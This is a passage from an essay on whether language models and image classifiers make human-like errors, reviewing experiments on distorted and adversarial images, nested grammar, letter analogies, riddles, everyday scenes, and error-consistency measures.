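Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, compared people with three image classifiers on twelve kinds of distortion, including blur, rotation, low contrast and random noise. The classifiers had learned 1,000 narrow labels, including over a hundred dog breeds, whereas people who see a German shepherd usually just say "dog". To make conditions equal, the experimenters sorted the labels into 16 everyday categories and had both people and classifiers choose among those.

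They also showed people each picture for only 200 milliseconds, followed by a patch of visual noise. In the brain, later stages of vision send signals back to earlier ones. These classifiers cannot do this, and a brief display leaves people little time for it. Most of the experiments had only five or six participants, but all twelve together produced 82,880 judgments.

People and classifiers did about equally well on pictures without colour or with altered colours. People did better on all the other distortions, by a small margin for low contrast and a larger one for noise, blur and rotation. The classifiers also began to favour particular answers as the pictures got worse. The classifier ResNet-152 labelled almost every picture with strong noise as a bottle, while people spread their answers fairly evenly over the 16 categories.

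People have had a lifetime of practice with rain, snow and bad light, so Geirhos and colleagues tried to make the comparison fairer by training new classifiers on distorted pictures. Each classifier beat people by a wide margin on the kind of distortion it had trained on, but the benefit rarely carried over to other kinds. Classifiers trained on uniform noise, which makes every pixel randomly lighter or darker, did little better than guessing on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. The reverse was also true. Even classifiers trained on eight kinds of distortion got only 11 to 14% right on a kind of noise left out of their training. Guessing would give about 6%, and a classifier trained on that noise got over 70%.

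The training closed the gap for one distortion but not for the next. Practice alone doesn't seem to explain why people did better, since they had never seen many of these exact distortions either. However, the experimenters did not test people on salt-and-pepper noise, and relied on informal comparisons to suggest that people would handle it about as well as uniform noise.

These results show that a gap can remain after an attempt to equalise practice. But the three classifiers are designs from the mid-2010s, so the results do not show how large the gap is for the image models of 2026.

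### Pictures altered to mislead

Small changes computed to make a classifier give a particular wrong answer are a harsher test than random noise, and people long assumed that such changes affect only machines. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested this assumption on 38 people. This is the experiment in which classifiers received pictures processed by a model of the retina.

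Participants saw a picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, then a series of masking patterns, and pressed a button to choose between two labels, such as cat and dog. The changes to the pictures were large enough for people to notice. They fooled two classifiers that had not been used to design them 57 to 89% of the time.

Anything that makes a picture messier could lower accuracy, so the experimenters also tested control pictures, to which they added the same pattern of changes upside down. Of the 35 people who sorted cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on the altered pictures than on the originals, and 22 were less accurate on them than on the controls. Averaged over all trials, the difference between the altered pictures and the controls was clear for cats and dogs and for two vegetables (p < 0.001), but borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05).

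In another control, both available answers were wrong. For example, participants might have to choose between "cat" and "dog" for a picture of an aeroplane that the experimenters had altered to make a classifier label it a dog. Participants chose the targeted label more than half the time, so the changes pushed them towards a particular answer.

People with unlimited time generally saw the altered pictures correctly. The evidence for this is fairly thin, consisting mainly of the experimenters' own inspection and an email survey of 13 participants about a picture of a spider that had often been mistaken for a snake. But it fits another result: altered pictures of aeroplanes and similar objects reliably swayed people who answered quickly but not those who answered slowly. Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations. Extra time may let feedback within the brain correct the first impression,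 or people with unlimited time may be just as easy to fool, but by changes this method cannot find.

The time limit was fair for testing whether the first moments of human vision resemble a classifier, because it removed a confound. But if the question is whether such changes mislead people as they mislead machines, the limit removed the difference being tested, since people are probably protected by having time to look.

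Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, limited the answers people could give instead of rushing them. They ran eight experiments online, most with 200 people. In all but one experiment, they told participants that a machine had labelled some pictures in surprising ways, and asked them to guess its labels. Many of the pictures were meaningless patterns that a classifier had taken for a familiar object, such as an orange-yellow blob labelled a bagel.

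| Choice of answers | People who agreed with the machine above chance | Pictures with agreement above chance |
|---|---|---|
| The machine's label or a random one | 98% | 94% |
| The machine's first or second choice | 91% | 71% |
| 48 labels | 88% | 79% |
| 48 labels, with the question "What is this?" | 90% | 81% |
| Altered digits, leaving out the original digit | 89% | 73% |

These percentages are less impressive than they look. With 48 labels, guessing matches the machine's choice about 2% of the time, so a participant could beat chance and still disagree with the machine on most pictures. In the experiment with two labels, people agreed with the machine 74% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. That is still far more agreement than one would expect if the classifier had responded only to features people cannot see.

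It was fair to restrict people's answers in the same way as the classifier's for the meaningless patterns, because these have no correct label. With the altered digits, however, participants could not give the correct answer. In a typical case, a few changed pixels made a classifier label a handwritten 4 as a 7, and participants had to say which digit it resembled *apart from* the 4. The experiment shows that people could find traces of a 7, but not that they would have mistaken the 4 for one.

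Zhou and Firestone point out that a cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it *is* a dog, and that a classifier that has to choose a label cannot express the difference. They also doubt that anyone could find the gibbon in the well-known altered panda. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) raises the related question of whether people would use such features to classify things even if they could recognise them.

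The same distinction matters for word problems. If experimenters asked adults which wrong answer a computer might give to the problem about Oliver's kiwis, many would probably say 185. This would show that people can spot the likely mistake. To find out how many people make it, the experimenters would have to ask them how many kiwis Oliver has.

### Nested sentences

Grammar makes a good test because nobody disputes the correct answer. In "The actors that the boy behind the daughters interrupts are famous", the boy does the interrupting, so the verb has to be the singular "interrupts". The plural nouns "actors" and "daughters" make the plural "interrupt" tempting. Linguists call such a sentence nested because one subject and its verb (boy, interrupts) stand between another subject and its verb (actors, are).

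In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) tested four versions of GPT-2 on sentences like this. They gave each model the beginning of a sentence and compared the probabilities it assigned to the singular and plural forms of the verb. Without a phrase such as "behind the daughters", the models almost always assigned the higher probability to the correct form of the inner verb. With those three words, they assigned it to the wrong form more than half the time when the three nouns were plural, singular and plural, as in the example.

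The human data came from an experiment that Lakretz had run in Milan with other colleagues, reported in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020). People also found the inner verb harder than the outer one, but did better than chance. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that the models fall short in processing nested structure.

But the people were much better prepared than GPT-2, which got no instructions or examples. The 61 students in Milan received instructions, practised on 40 sentences at the start of each of two sessions, and were told after every sentence whether they had judged it correctly. They judged 540 sentences in all.

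In *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, Lampinen (2024) pointed out this inequality and tried to reduce it. He tested Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and a smaller model with 7 billion. Before each test sentence, he placed two or eight correct sentences, such as "The computer that the children build is fancy." These sentences shared no nouns or verbs with the test sentence, and none had the hardest pattern of plural, singular and plural. The table gives error rates on the inner verb for that pattern.

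| Solver | Preparation | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | none | 91.8% |
| Chinchilla | two sentences | 19.2% |
| Chinchilla | eight sentences | 15.8% |
| Smaller model | eight sentences | 21.6% |
| Chinchilla, with one more level of nesting | eight sentences | 38.7% |
| People, first time after training | 40 practice trials | 53.7% |

With an extra level of nesting, Chinchilla still made fewer errors than people made on the easier version over the whole experiment. The review *Language Models as Models of Language* takes these results to suggest that, given a few examples, such models can handle complex nesting as well as people.

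The examples probably did not teach Chinchilla the rule, because it also did much better than people after eight sentences with no nesting, such as "The magician says that the journalist is nice." Adding nested sentences to the examples lowered the error rate only slightly further. Lampinen also searched the model's training text and found none of the test sentences, and only 181 matches for a much looser pattern. He read 50 of these, and all began with a singular noun, usually in the phrase "The fact that".

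Lampinen's explanation is that Chinchilla learned to continue every kind of text on the internet, including jokes and hurried forum comments. Without context, nothing in the prompt indicates that the continuation should be correct. He compares testing the model this way to shouting a question at a stranger in the street. The examples indicate what kind of text comes next, much as an experimenter's instructions tell a student what to do.

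Careless writing probably doesn't fully explain an error rate of 91.8%, though. At least seven of the 43 sentences in Lampinen's sample that really were nested contained clear grammatical errors. If that is typical, a model that imitated its training text would have a much lower error rate. Lampinen also suggests that a model may have a fixed preference for one form of the verb, which determines its choice whenever the evidence for the correct form is weak. If so, the examples strengthen that evidence enough to overcome the preference. Both explanations imply that Chinchilla had learned the necessary grammar before it saw the examples, though not that it would reliably use that grammar without them.

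Instructions helped Chinchilla much less than examples did. Telling it that it was about to take part in a study of language comprehension and should use correct grammar made little difference. Introducing the sentences as difficult but correct ones chosen by the linguist Noam Chomsky generally lowered the error rate, but it stayed above 50% on the hardest pattern. Giving people and models the same instructions would therefore have made their conditions only nominally equal.

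By the end of the experiment, people had seen hundreds of sentences, so Lampinen also checked how they did the first time they met each kind of error after training. They missed the error 53.7% of the time on the hardest pattern and 61.8% of the time on another. This suggests that people may start at chance level too.

The evidence for this is weak. Each of these figures rests on about 55 answers, so the margin of error is roughly 13 points either way. The true error rate on the hardest pattern could be 50%, or it could be the somewhat lower rate that people had over the whole experiment. People's errors on this pattern became rarer with repetition, but not significantly (p = 0.063). Everyone had also already done 40 practice trials, so nobody knows how people do with no preparation, which would be the real counterpart to GPT-2's test.

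Lampinen's changes also left some conditions unequal. He notes that the people read Italian and the models English, and that people could wait until the end of the sentence to report an error, while a model had to choose the verb at once. The measures also differ. The models chose between two verbs, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The students judged whether a sentence was correct, and an error meant that they had failed to notice a mistake in it. A student inclined to answer "incorrect" would miss few mistakes without understanding the grammar any better, so 50% is a rough benchmark for people at best.

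The students also had a handicap that the examples don't address. They saw one word every half second and could not look back, whereas the whole beginning of the sentence stays in a model's input. With the sentence on paper and a minute to think, most of them would probably have found the boy who interrupts. Lampinen's results are good evidence that large models can handle these sentences, but weaker evidence that people handle them worse, because the rapid display may account for many of the human errors.

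### Letter puzzles

In a letter-string analogy, a solver sees one sequence of letters change and has to change another in the same way. If "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", then "i j k l" should become "i j k m". In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) compared GPT-3 with people on a range of analogy problems and found that it matched or outperformed them in most settings. They concluded that GPT-3 could solve such problems without training on them.

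The ordinary alphabet appears countless times in any large body of text, so GPT-3 might have completed familiar sequences without grasping the analogy. *Response* (2023), a reply to Webb and colleagues, describes a test in which the order of the alphabet is new. Each problem comes after a made-up alphabet that begins

x y l k w b f z t n j r q a

and continues through the other twelve letters. Suppose that "x y l k" becomes "x y l w". What does "t n j r" become?

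1. In the made-up alphabet, x, y, l and k are neighbours in that order.
2. The last letter, k, has changed to w, which comes right after it. So the rule is to replace the last letter with the next one.
3. The letters t, n, j and r are also neighbours in order, and the next letter after r is q.
4. The answer is "t n j q".

A solver who understood the rule but reverted to the ordinary alphabet would answer "t n j s". In a harder version, the last letter moves two places instead of one, so k becomes b and r becomes a.

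Lewis and Mitchell scrambled the alphabet in a similar way and found that models fell behind people. In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) defended their original conclusion. They argued that the scrambled problems also test counting, which is a separate skill from analogy and a known weakness of language models. They presented evidence that models can solve the scrambled problems too.

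The worked example requires very little counting, whether counting is an auxiliary factor or part of the task. A solver who sees the alphabet on the page can find r and read off the next letter without knowing that r is the twelfth. Only the version with two places requires counting, and only up to two. However, every scrambled problem requires looking up letters in an unfamiliar order.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) reports tests in which people and three GPT models solved problems using alphabets with 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters out of place, or with symbols in place of letters. To check directly whether the models could follow the new order, the tests also had them name the letters just before and after a given one. The models were usually right, so they probably understood what "next" means in a new alphabet.

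Still, a model can pass this check and then fail the puzzle because it is slightly weak at the skill the check tests. The worked example takes about five lookups: three to see that "x y l k" is in order, one to get from k to w, and one to get from r to q. If a model gets each lookup right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all five right only 77% of the time (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). A model that sees the analogy could therefore still fail a sizeable share of the puzzles because of a small weakness in lookup.

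Looking up letters seems auxiliary if the aim is to test whether a solver can recognise that two changes are alike. A person who sees the rule and then misreads the list has understood the analogy. But the critics scrambled the alphabet to find out whether the models' success depended on familiar sequences. They were therefore testing whether a model can handle an unfamiliar order, and a model that cannot has failed, whatever the reason. People also know the ordinary alphabet by heart, but scrambling it hurt their performance less than the models'.

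An experimenter could separate looking up letters from finding the rule by printing every letter's successor next to the problem (x→y, y→l, l→k and so on), so that the solver only has to find the rule. If models then did as well as people given the same list, the models' difficulty was with the lookups. Wrong answers would also help identify the cause of an error. The answer "t n j s" points to a habit learned from the ordinary alphabet, and "t n j a" points to a slip of one place.

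*Response* also suggests a more modest use for human data. Its comparison with people is a check that the altered problems are valid, not evidence for or against analogical reasoning in GPT-3. If people can solve the problems, then the problems make sense and have an answer. This use avoids the question of equal conditions almost entirely. The added clauses in GSM-NoOp were never checked in this way.

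### Helping the model or limiting the person

The experimenters in these cases either helped the machine, with examples or extra training, or limited the people, with brief displays and restricted answers. These adjustments support different conclusions. If a model succeeds after help that did not contain the answer, it has the capacity in question, or can at least acquire it from very little help. Limiting people cannot show that a model has a capacity. A person who sees a cat for 63 milliseconds and calls it a dog can still recognise cats, but the error is no reason to think a classifier can. At most, it suggests that people and machines share part of the recognition process.

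Help for a model is suspect when it improves performance only on the cases it covered. Lampinen's examples pass this test, because they came from easy sentences, or even sentences without nesting, and Chinchilla also improved on harder ones. Extra training on distorted pictures fails it, because the classifiers improved on the noise they were trained on but still failed on a similar kind. The examples mostly removed a confound, which was that Chinchilla had been given no indication of the task. The extra training mostly hid a difference between people and the classifiers, which was that people can cope with distortions they have not practised.

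A limit on people is suspect when it removes something they would normally use to avoid the error. Time to look helps people identify altered pictures correctly, and the freedom to say "it's still a 4" helps them with altered digits. Rereading probably helps them understand nested sentences. Such limits are useful for studying how vision or reading works, but the resulting errors are a poor excuse for a model's errors, since people would not have made them under normal conditions.

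People solving a word problem with an irrelevant clause should therefore have plenty of time, the full text and scratch paper. They should also see eight worked solutions before each problem, as the models did in the original test of GSM-NoOp. Without these solutions, the comparison would be unfair to people, just as the test of GPT-2 was unfair to the model.

Those worked solutions also limit Lampinen's defence. In the grammar test, two easy sentences cut Chinchilla's errors on the hardest pattern from 92% to 19%. On GSM-NoOp, eight solutions that each ignored an irrelevant clause did not help Llama3-8b. Llama3-8b had more guidance than Chinchilla and still made errors, so a lack of orientation does not explain its errors well.

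## Experiments that compare which problems people and models get wrong

Suppose a pupil and a language model each solve 90 of 100 word problems. The pupil fails ten that need long division, and the model fails ten that contain an irrelevant remark. A teacher would help them in different ways, and an employer would have to check different parts of their work. Their total scores don't show this difference, so some researchers compare results problem by problem.

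### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure for this, which they call error consistency. It starts from observed agreement, the share of problems that two solvers either both get right or both get wrong. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, especially if both are usually right. The measure removes that part with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

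kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is what two solvers with these accuracies would show if their errors were independent. If each is 90% correct, both will be right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of problems and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they agree by chance on 82%. If they actually agree on 90%, then

kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18 ≈ 0.44.

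When two solvers each fail ten of 100 problems, a kappa of 0.44 means that five of those failures are on the same problems. By chance, they would share about one.

| Failures in common, out of ten each | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | −0.11 |
| 1 | 82% | 0 |
| 5 | 90% | 0.44 |
| 10 | 100% | 1 |

Kappa is unstable when errors are rare. In this example, one more shared failure raises it by 0.11. Kappa also can't reach 1 if the two accuracies differ. A solver who is right 71% of the time and one who is right 90% of the time must disagree on at least 19% of problems, which limits their kappa to about 0.43. A strong model can therefore get a low kappa with people partly because it makes fewer mistakes.

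Error consistency also ignores which wrong answer a solver gives. On the problem about Oliver's kiwis, a model that subtracts the small ones answers 185, and a pupil who forgets to double Friday's number answers 146. The measure counts these answers as agreement, although the two errors are unrelated.

Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to image classifiers, using pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The average kappa was 0.33 between two people, but only 0.07 between a person and the classifier ResNet-50. CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system, also had a kappa of 0.07 with people, but 0.71 with ResNet-50. A machine's kappa with people should be compared with the 0.33 between two people, since people's own errors are far from identical.

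Image models have improved since then, but *LAION-C* (2025) still reports values of only 0.15 to 0.45 between models and people. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) added margins of error to earlier results for image models. People still agreed more with each other than with models, but the margins were too wide to show which models were most like people.

### Everyday scenes

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) report in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* that language models and people have trouble with many of the same questions about everyday events. The researchers wrote 433 short scenes, each with a missing word and two options to fill it. In one scene, the soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either "warmer" or "colder". People and models do well on this. If the soup is on the *table* instead, the right answer is "colder", but both often still choose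 "warmer".

That one-word change alters the correct answer, but other changes don't. If Chicago or a painting is north of Ali and he turns around, it is still north of him. People were right 64% of the time about distant places such as cities and 58% of the time about nearby objects, a small gap given the margins of error. The gap was much bigger in another set of scenes. When coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79% of people correctly said that the coffee would get colder, but fewer than 1% correctly said the same of stew.

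The main experiment used answers from 142 online workers, who each saw 55 scenes, and from 46 models, 42 open-weight and four proprietary. People were right 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Gemma-4-12b, a fairly small open model, best matched people's pattern of results and was right 61% of the time. The table compares people's accuracy with how strongly this model favoured the right answer. A negative number means the model favoured the wrong answer.

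| Type of question | People's accuracy | Gemma's preference for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| An action changes an object's state | 92% | 15.7 |
| An action moves an object | 88% | 12.0 |
| An action leaves an object's state unchanged | 79% | 2.7 |
| Front, back, left or right of a distant place | 75% | 4.5 |
| An action does not move an object | 70% | −1.0 |
| Front, back, left or right of a nearby object | 67% | 1.3 |
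| Compass direction of a distant place | 64% | −2.5 |
| Compass direction of a nearby object | 58% | −7.3 |

Studdiford and Lupyan sorted the scenes into 11 categories and asked about either the cause or the outcome, giving 22 averages for people and 22 for the model. The correlation between the two sets was 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect match. This overstates the similarity somewhat, because averaging removes much of the variation between individual questions, and because gemma-4-12b was the best match out of 46 models. On the set of scenes that includes the coffee and the stew, the correlation across individual questions was 0.40, so the model's preferences accounted for about 16% of the variation in people's accuracy. The same types of question are clearly hard for both people and models, but the match on individual questions is weaker.

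The strongest models were less like people. DeepSeek-R1 was right 90% of the time and GPT-5.2 87%, and they avoided many of the mistakes that people made. But DeepSeek-R1 wrote longer reasoning on the questions that people found harder, so what was difficult for people and for the model still matched to some extent, even though the model made few errors.

Online workers may not read carefully, and Studdiford and Lupyan excluded 20 who failed attention checks or answered in less than a second on average. They also gave a second group some questions again later in the session. (The paper puts this group at 70 people in one place and 49 in another.) This group's answers were more consistent than random guessing would produce. People's scores on the two occasions had a correlation of 0.60, and a wrong answer the first time multiplied the odds of a wrong answer the second time by 3.84.

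The repeat test is good evidence against momentary slips, though some people may have remembered their first choice and repeated it. It does not rule out that people understood the scene differently from the experimenters. Someone who reads about a stew on a table and a stove being turned on may assume that Ali is about to cook the stew. When nearly everyone gives the "wrong" answer, the answer key should be rechecked. People in the repeat test had to write a short justification, so a similar test of the stew question could separate those who overlooked the table from those who imagined Ali cooking the stew next.

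### Riddles and their look-alikes

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite in *The Riddle Riddle*. People and models had similar accuracy across all the questions (65.8% and 67.9%), but people failed mostly on genuine riddles, while models failed mostly on questions that only looked like riddles.

The researchers collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to make a look-alike without the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is called Sunday. In the look-alike he leaves on Monday, and the answer is that Monday comes after Sunday. Another riddle asks what has keys but can't open locks (a piano), and its look-alike asks what has keys and *can* open locks.

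Nine models answered each of the 60 questions ten times, in separate conversations, for a total of 5,400 responses. The models had to give one definite answer and a one-sentence explanation, without the long reasoning that some models can produce first. The human participants were 100 adults from Princeton University's participant pool. Each sat in a quiet room, without a time limit, and wrote answers on paper to three riddles and three look-alikes.

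| Solver | Riddles recalled almost word for word | Accuracy on riddles | Accuracy on look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
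| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |
| All nine models | | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | | 50.5% | 80.5% |

Removing the trick cut the models' odds of a right answer from about 5.6 to 1.0 and raised people's from 1.0 to 4.1. This difference between people and models is very unlikely to be due to chance (β = −3.85, z = −16.58, p < .001). The accuracies above count any answer that logically resolves the question. The researchers had originally planned to accept only one answer per question, and by that rule people still did worse on riddles (36.7%) than on look-alikes (77.4%).

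Models and people also made different types of error. On look-alikes, 90.8% of the models' errors came from looking for a trick that was not there. On riddles, 57.6% of people's errors came from taking the riddle literally. In most of the other cases, people probably suspected a trick but found the wrong one.

People gave a plain answer most of the time, even though they know at least as well as the models do that "How is this possible?" suggests that something needs an unusual explanation. The question's wording is therefore a weak defense of the models' answers.

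However, the people and the models were tested under different conditions. People saw six questions in a row, half of them plain, so they could learn that not every question had a trick. The models saw each question alone. Lampinen's two example sentences made a large difference to Chinchilla's performance on grammar, and showing the models a couple of plain questions first might have a similar effect here. People could also think before they wrote, while the models had to answer almost at once. A fairer comparison would give each person a single question and let the models reason before answering.

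To test whether the models remembered the riddles, Fascendini and colleagues gave them the first 40% of each riddle and asked them to continue it word for word. Models that recalled more riddles also solved more of them (a rank correlation of 0.88). Models were more likely to solve a riddle they recalled better, but less likely to answer its look-alike correctly. An increase of one standard deviation in recall multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.43 for the riddle and by 0.76 for the look-alike.

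A model can recall a riddle and still correctly answer a look-alike that asks a different question. Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but answered 86.0% of the look-alikes correctly, compared with 34.6% for Claude.

### How both results can hold

The two experiments may be more compatible than their conclusions suggest. In both, solvers go wrong when a question resembles something familiar but a detail makes the usual answer wrong. The experiments differ in what is familiar and to whom. People know from experience that food gets warmer once somebody turns on the stove, and models have learned the same association from text, so both are prone to the same error about the soup.

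Several models could reproduce many of the riddles almost word for word, whereas few of the Princeton participants seem to have known them. The researchers excluded only 8 of 600 human answers because the participant already knew the riddle. People who have never heard a riddle, such as the one about the horse called Sunday, can't be misled by remembering it.

If this explanation is right, people who know the riddles well should make the same errors as the models on the look-alikes more often than other people do. The Moses illusion suggests they might, since people who know the story of the ark often answer the altered question as if it were the usual one. Experimenters could teach one group the 30 riddles, wait a week and then give the look-alikes to both that group and an untaught one. If the taught group did as well as the untaught group, the models' errors would look much less human.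 Excluding people who already knew a riddle made sense for measuring whether people can *solve* riddles, but those people were the closest human counterpart to the models.

**The choice of models** also affects the results. Studdiford and Lupyan found the closest match in a small model that was wrong 39% of the time. If they had tested only DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, they would mainly have reported that models outperform people. Fascendini and colleagues tested mostly large models, which had memorized more riddles. The three that recalled the fewest riddles all did better on the look-alikes than five of the other six. Claude Opus 4.6, which was the best at riddles, was the worst at look-alikes, so a generally strong model is not always safer.

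The participants also differed. An online worker who presses one of two keys 55 times has less reason to reread each question than someone who writes six answers in a quiet room. The workers could therefore have made consistent errors because they consistently read quickly. If Princeton students with pen and paper still said that the soup on the table gets warmer, that would show a more serious fault in human reasoning than the workers' results do. If the students rarely said so, the models resembled people in a hurry, which is a weaker defence of the models.

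The question format may also have made errors about the soup look more alike. With only two options, any person and model who both answer incorrectly give the same wrong answer. In the riddle experiment, solvers produced their own answers and could give many different wrong ones.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

Multiple-choice questions with several wrong options allow a closer comparison. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) used 3,202 four-option school questions on subjects from mathematics to reading comprehension. At least 50 students had answered each question, and on average 60.5% of them got it right. The models came from the Qwen and Llama families and had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

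The researchers first tested whether models gave higher probabilities to the wrong options that more students had chosen. When a model saw all four options and had to pick a letter, the correlation was between 0.28 and 0.37 for models with at least 7 billion parameters. When the researchers instead measured how probable the model found the text of each option on its own, the correlation was 0.13 to 0.18. The first method is closer to the students' situation, because they also see all the options together. These correlations are moderate to weak, and the result for any single question is very noisy because the formula compares only three wrong options.

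Then they looked only at questions that a model got wrong. Each question had three wrong options, so a model that picked among them at random would choose the students' most common mistake a third of the time.

| Model | Questions it got wrong | Share where it chose the students' most common wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion parameters | 1,781 | 51.6% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 1,259 | 51.4% |
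| Qwen, 14 billion | 561 | 58.6% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 747 | 54.2% |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 435 | 59.3% |

The largest Qwen model made about a quarter as many errors as the smallest, but its remaining errors were at least as similar to students' errors. This differs from the everyday scenes, where the most accurate models were less like people. The difference is partly because Liu and colleagues left out every question the model got right, so avoiding students' mistakes didn't lower a model's measured similarity.

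It is hard to say whether 59.3% is high. The natural comparison is with how often students who get a question wrong choose its most common wrong answer, rather than with 100%, and Liu and colleagues do not report this rate for their whole set of questions. In one example from the paper, 30% of students choose wrong option B, 20% choose C and 15% choose D, so the rate is 30/65, or 46%. If the overall rate is near 50%, the models choose the most common mistake about as often as students who answer wrongly.

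Agreement above a third can also arise without a shared misconception. A test writer may include one tempting wrong answer and two absurd ones that almost any solver who knows something about the subject will avoid. Suppose a question asks for 3/4 + 1/4 and offers 4/8, 17 and 200 as wrong answers. A pupil may choose 4/8 because she adds the numerators and the denominators, while a model may choose it because it is the only fraction listed. To show that both erred for the same reason, an experimenter would need follow-up questions for which these two explanations predict different answers.

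### When human raters agree

Some researchers use agreement between people as a sign of how hard an item is, and expect models to do better where people agree more. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) tested this expectation on the grading of schoolchildren's short written answers. It combined 890 results from eight studies that all used the same ten exam questions. Each result measured how well a model's grades matched human ones, using a version of kappa that counts large differences between grades more than small ones.

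Agreement between two human graders on a question did not predict how well the models graded it (estimated effect 0.00, 95% interval −0.27 to 0.28). One question asked pupils to name a character trait of a girl called Rose and support it with a detail from the story. Human graders agreed almost perfectly (0.968), but GPT-4 reached only 0.495. Hardy noticed that models often gave credit for answers such as "frustrated" or "helping", which describe a passing emotion or an action rather than a lasting trait.

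Hardy concludes that human difficulty does not explain model difficulty, but the evidence supports a narrower claim. The 890 results cover only ten questions, so the estimate is based on ten levels of human agreement, and its interval includes both moderate positive and moderate negative relationships.

More importantly, agreement between raters doesn't measure difficulty. Hardy attributes disagreement between graders to ambiguous answers, vague grading rules and personal judgment. Two graders may find an answer easy to grade and still disagree because the rules don't specify whether "helping" counts as a trait. People can also agree on a wrong answer. By the experimenters' key, the question about the stew was the hardest one for people, yet more than 99% of them gave the same response. To find out whether people respond correctly, and with how much effort, researchers need separate measurements,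 such as accuracy against an independent key or response time.

The grading results are a good reason not to assume that a model will be reliable wherever people are unanimous. But Hardy did not measure how often the human graders made errors, so the results don't show that the problems people get wrong are unrelated to the ones models get wrong.

### From similar errors to similar causes

Identical errors would not prove that two solvers work alike. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of two computer programs that sort a list by different methods but always produce the same output. They treat similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for two solvers to share a strategy. I would call them necessary only when the errors are systematic, since two pupils who add in exactly the same way can still slip on different sums.

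People and models can also make similar errors because some questions are harder for almost any solver. A scene in which two people face each other and one turns around has more directions to track than a scene with one person, so a person and a model could both do worse on it even if they handle directions in completely different ways. Pairs such as the coffee and the stew are more informative, because only the content changes and the steps needed for the answer stay the same. If both solvers do worse on the stew, the content affects both, though possibly for different reasons. For example, a model could have learned a human mistake from text in which people made it.

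Studdiford and Lupyan therefore also examined the models' attention heads, components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Some heads responded mainly to content, such as whether the object north of Ali was a painting or a mountain, and others mainly to the abstract relation, such as whether the object was north or south of him. When they switched off the content-sensitive heads in gemma-4-12b, the model's preferences quickly became less similar to people's answers. Switching off the relation-sensitive heads affected the similarity less than switching off heads at random.

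This is fairly strong evidence that sensitivity to content produces the human-like pattern in this model. It is much weaker evidence about people, because nobody can switch off the corresponding parts of a person's brain and repeat the test. Studdiford and Lupyan argue that everyday human reasoning also relies heavily on matching patterns, and the behaviour they report fits that view. It would also fit people who understand the scene abstractly but read too quickly to use that understanding. They accept that people *can* reason abstractly, and point out that somebody who gets the painting wrong can step back and see the mistake.

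Opposite errors show that different things trigger mistakes in people and in models, which is part of what it means for errors to differ in kind. But this evidence is not conclusive either, because the models had apparently memorised many of the riddles and most participants had not. The same tendency to follow a familiar pattern could produce opposite results in solvers with different experience.

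An experimenter could help separate these possibilities by testing remedies, such as telling both people and models that some of the questions contain no trick, or asking them to restate where the soup is before they answer. If restating the scene removed people's errors but not a model's, that would suggest that inattentive reading caused the people's errors but not the model's.

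## Evidence about what causes the errors

The claim that model errors differ in kind from human errors can mean that different inputs trigger them, that different processes produce them, or that different remedies remove them. One of these can be true without the others. A pupil and a model might both fail on long, tangled sentences, the pupil because she has forgotten the beginning and the model for some other reason. Their errors would then share a trigger but not a process. The same remedy can also help both for different reasons. Scratch paper saves a person from having to remember intermediate results, whereas writing out steps gives a model more computation.

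The triggers of errors are the easiest to study, because an experimenter only needs to change the input and count the errors. The riddles and everyday scenes that people and models got wrong are evidence about triggers. The processes that produce errors are harder to study, because two quite different processes can give the same wrong answer.

### How added text can change an answer

Nearly all well-known language models are transformers, a type of neural network built around attention heads. A head works roughly like this:

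1. For the token that the model is processing, the head gives a score to each token it can draw on. A higher score means a better match.
2. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total.
3. The head combines information from the tokens in proportion to their weights.

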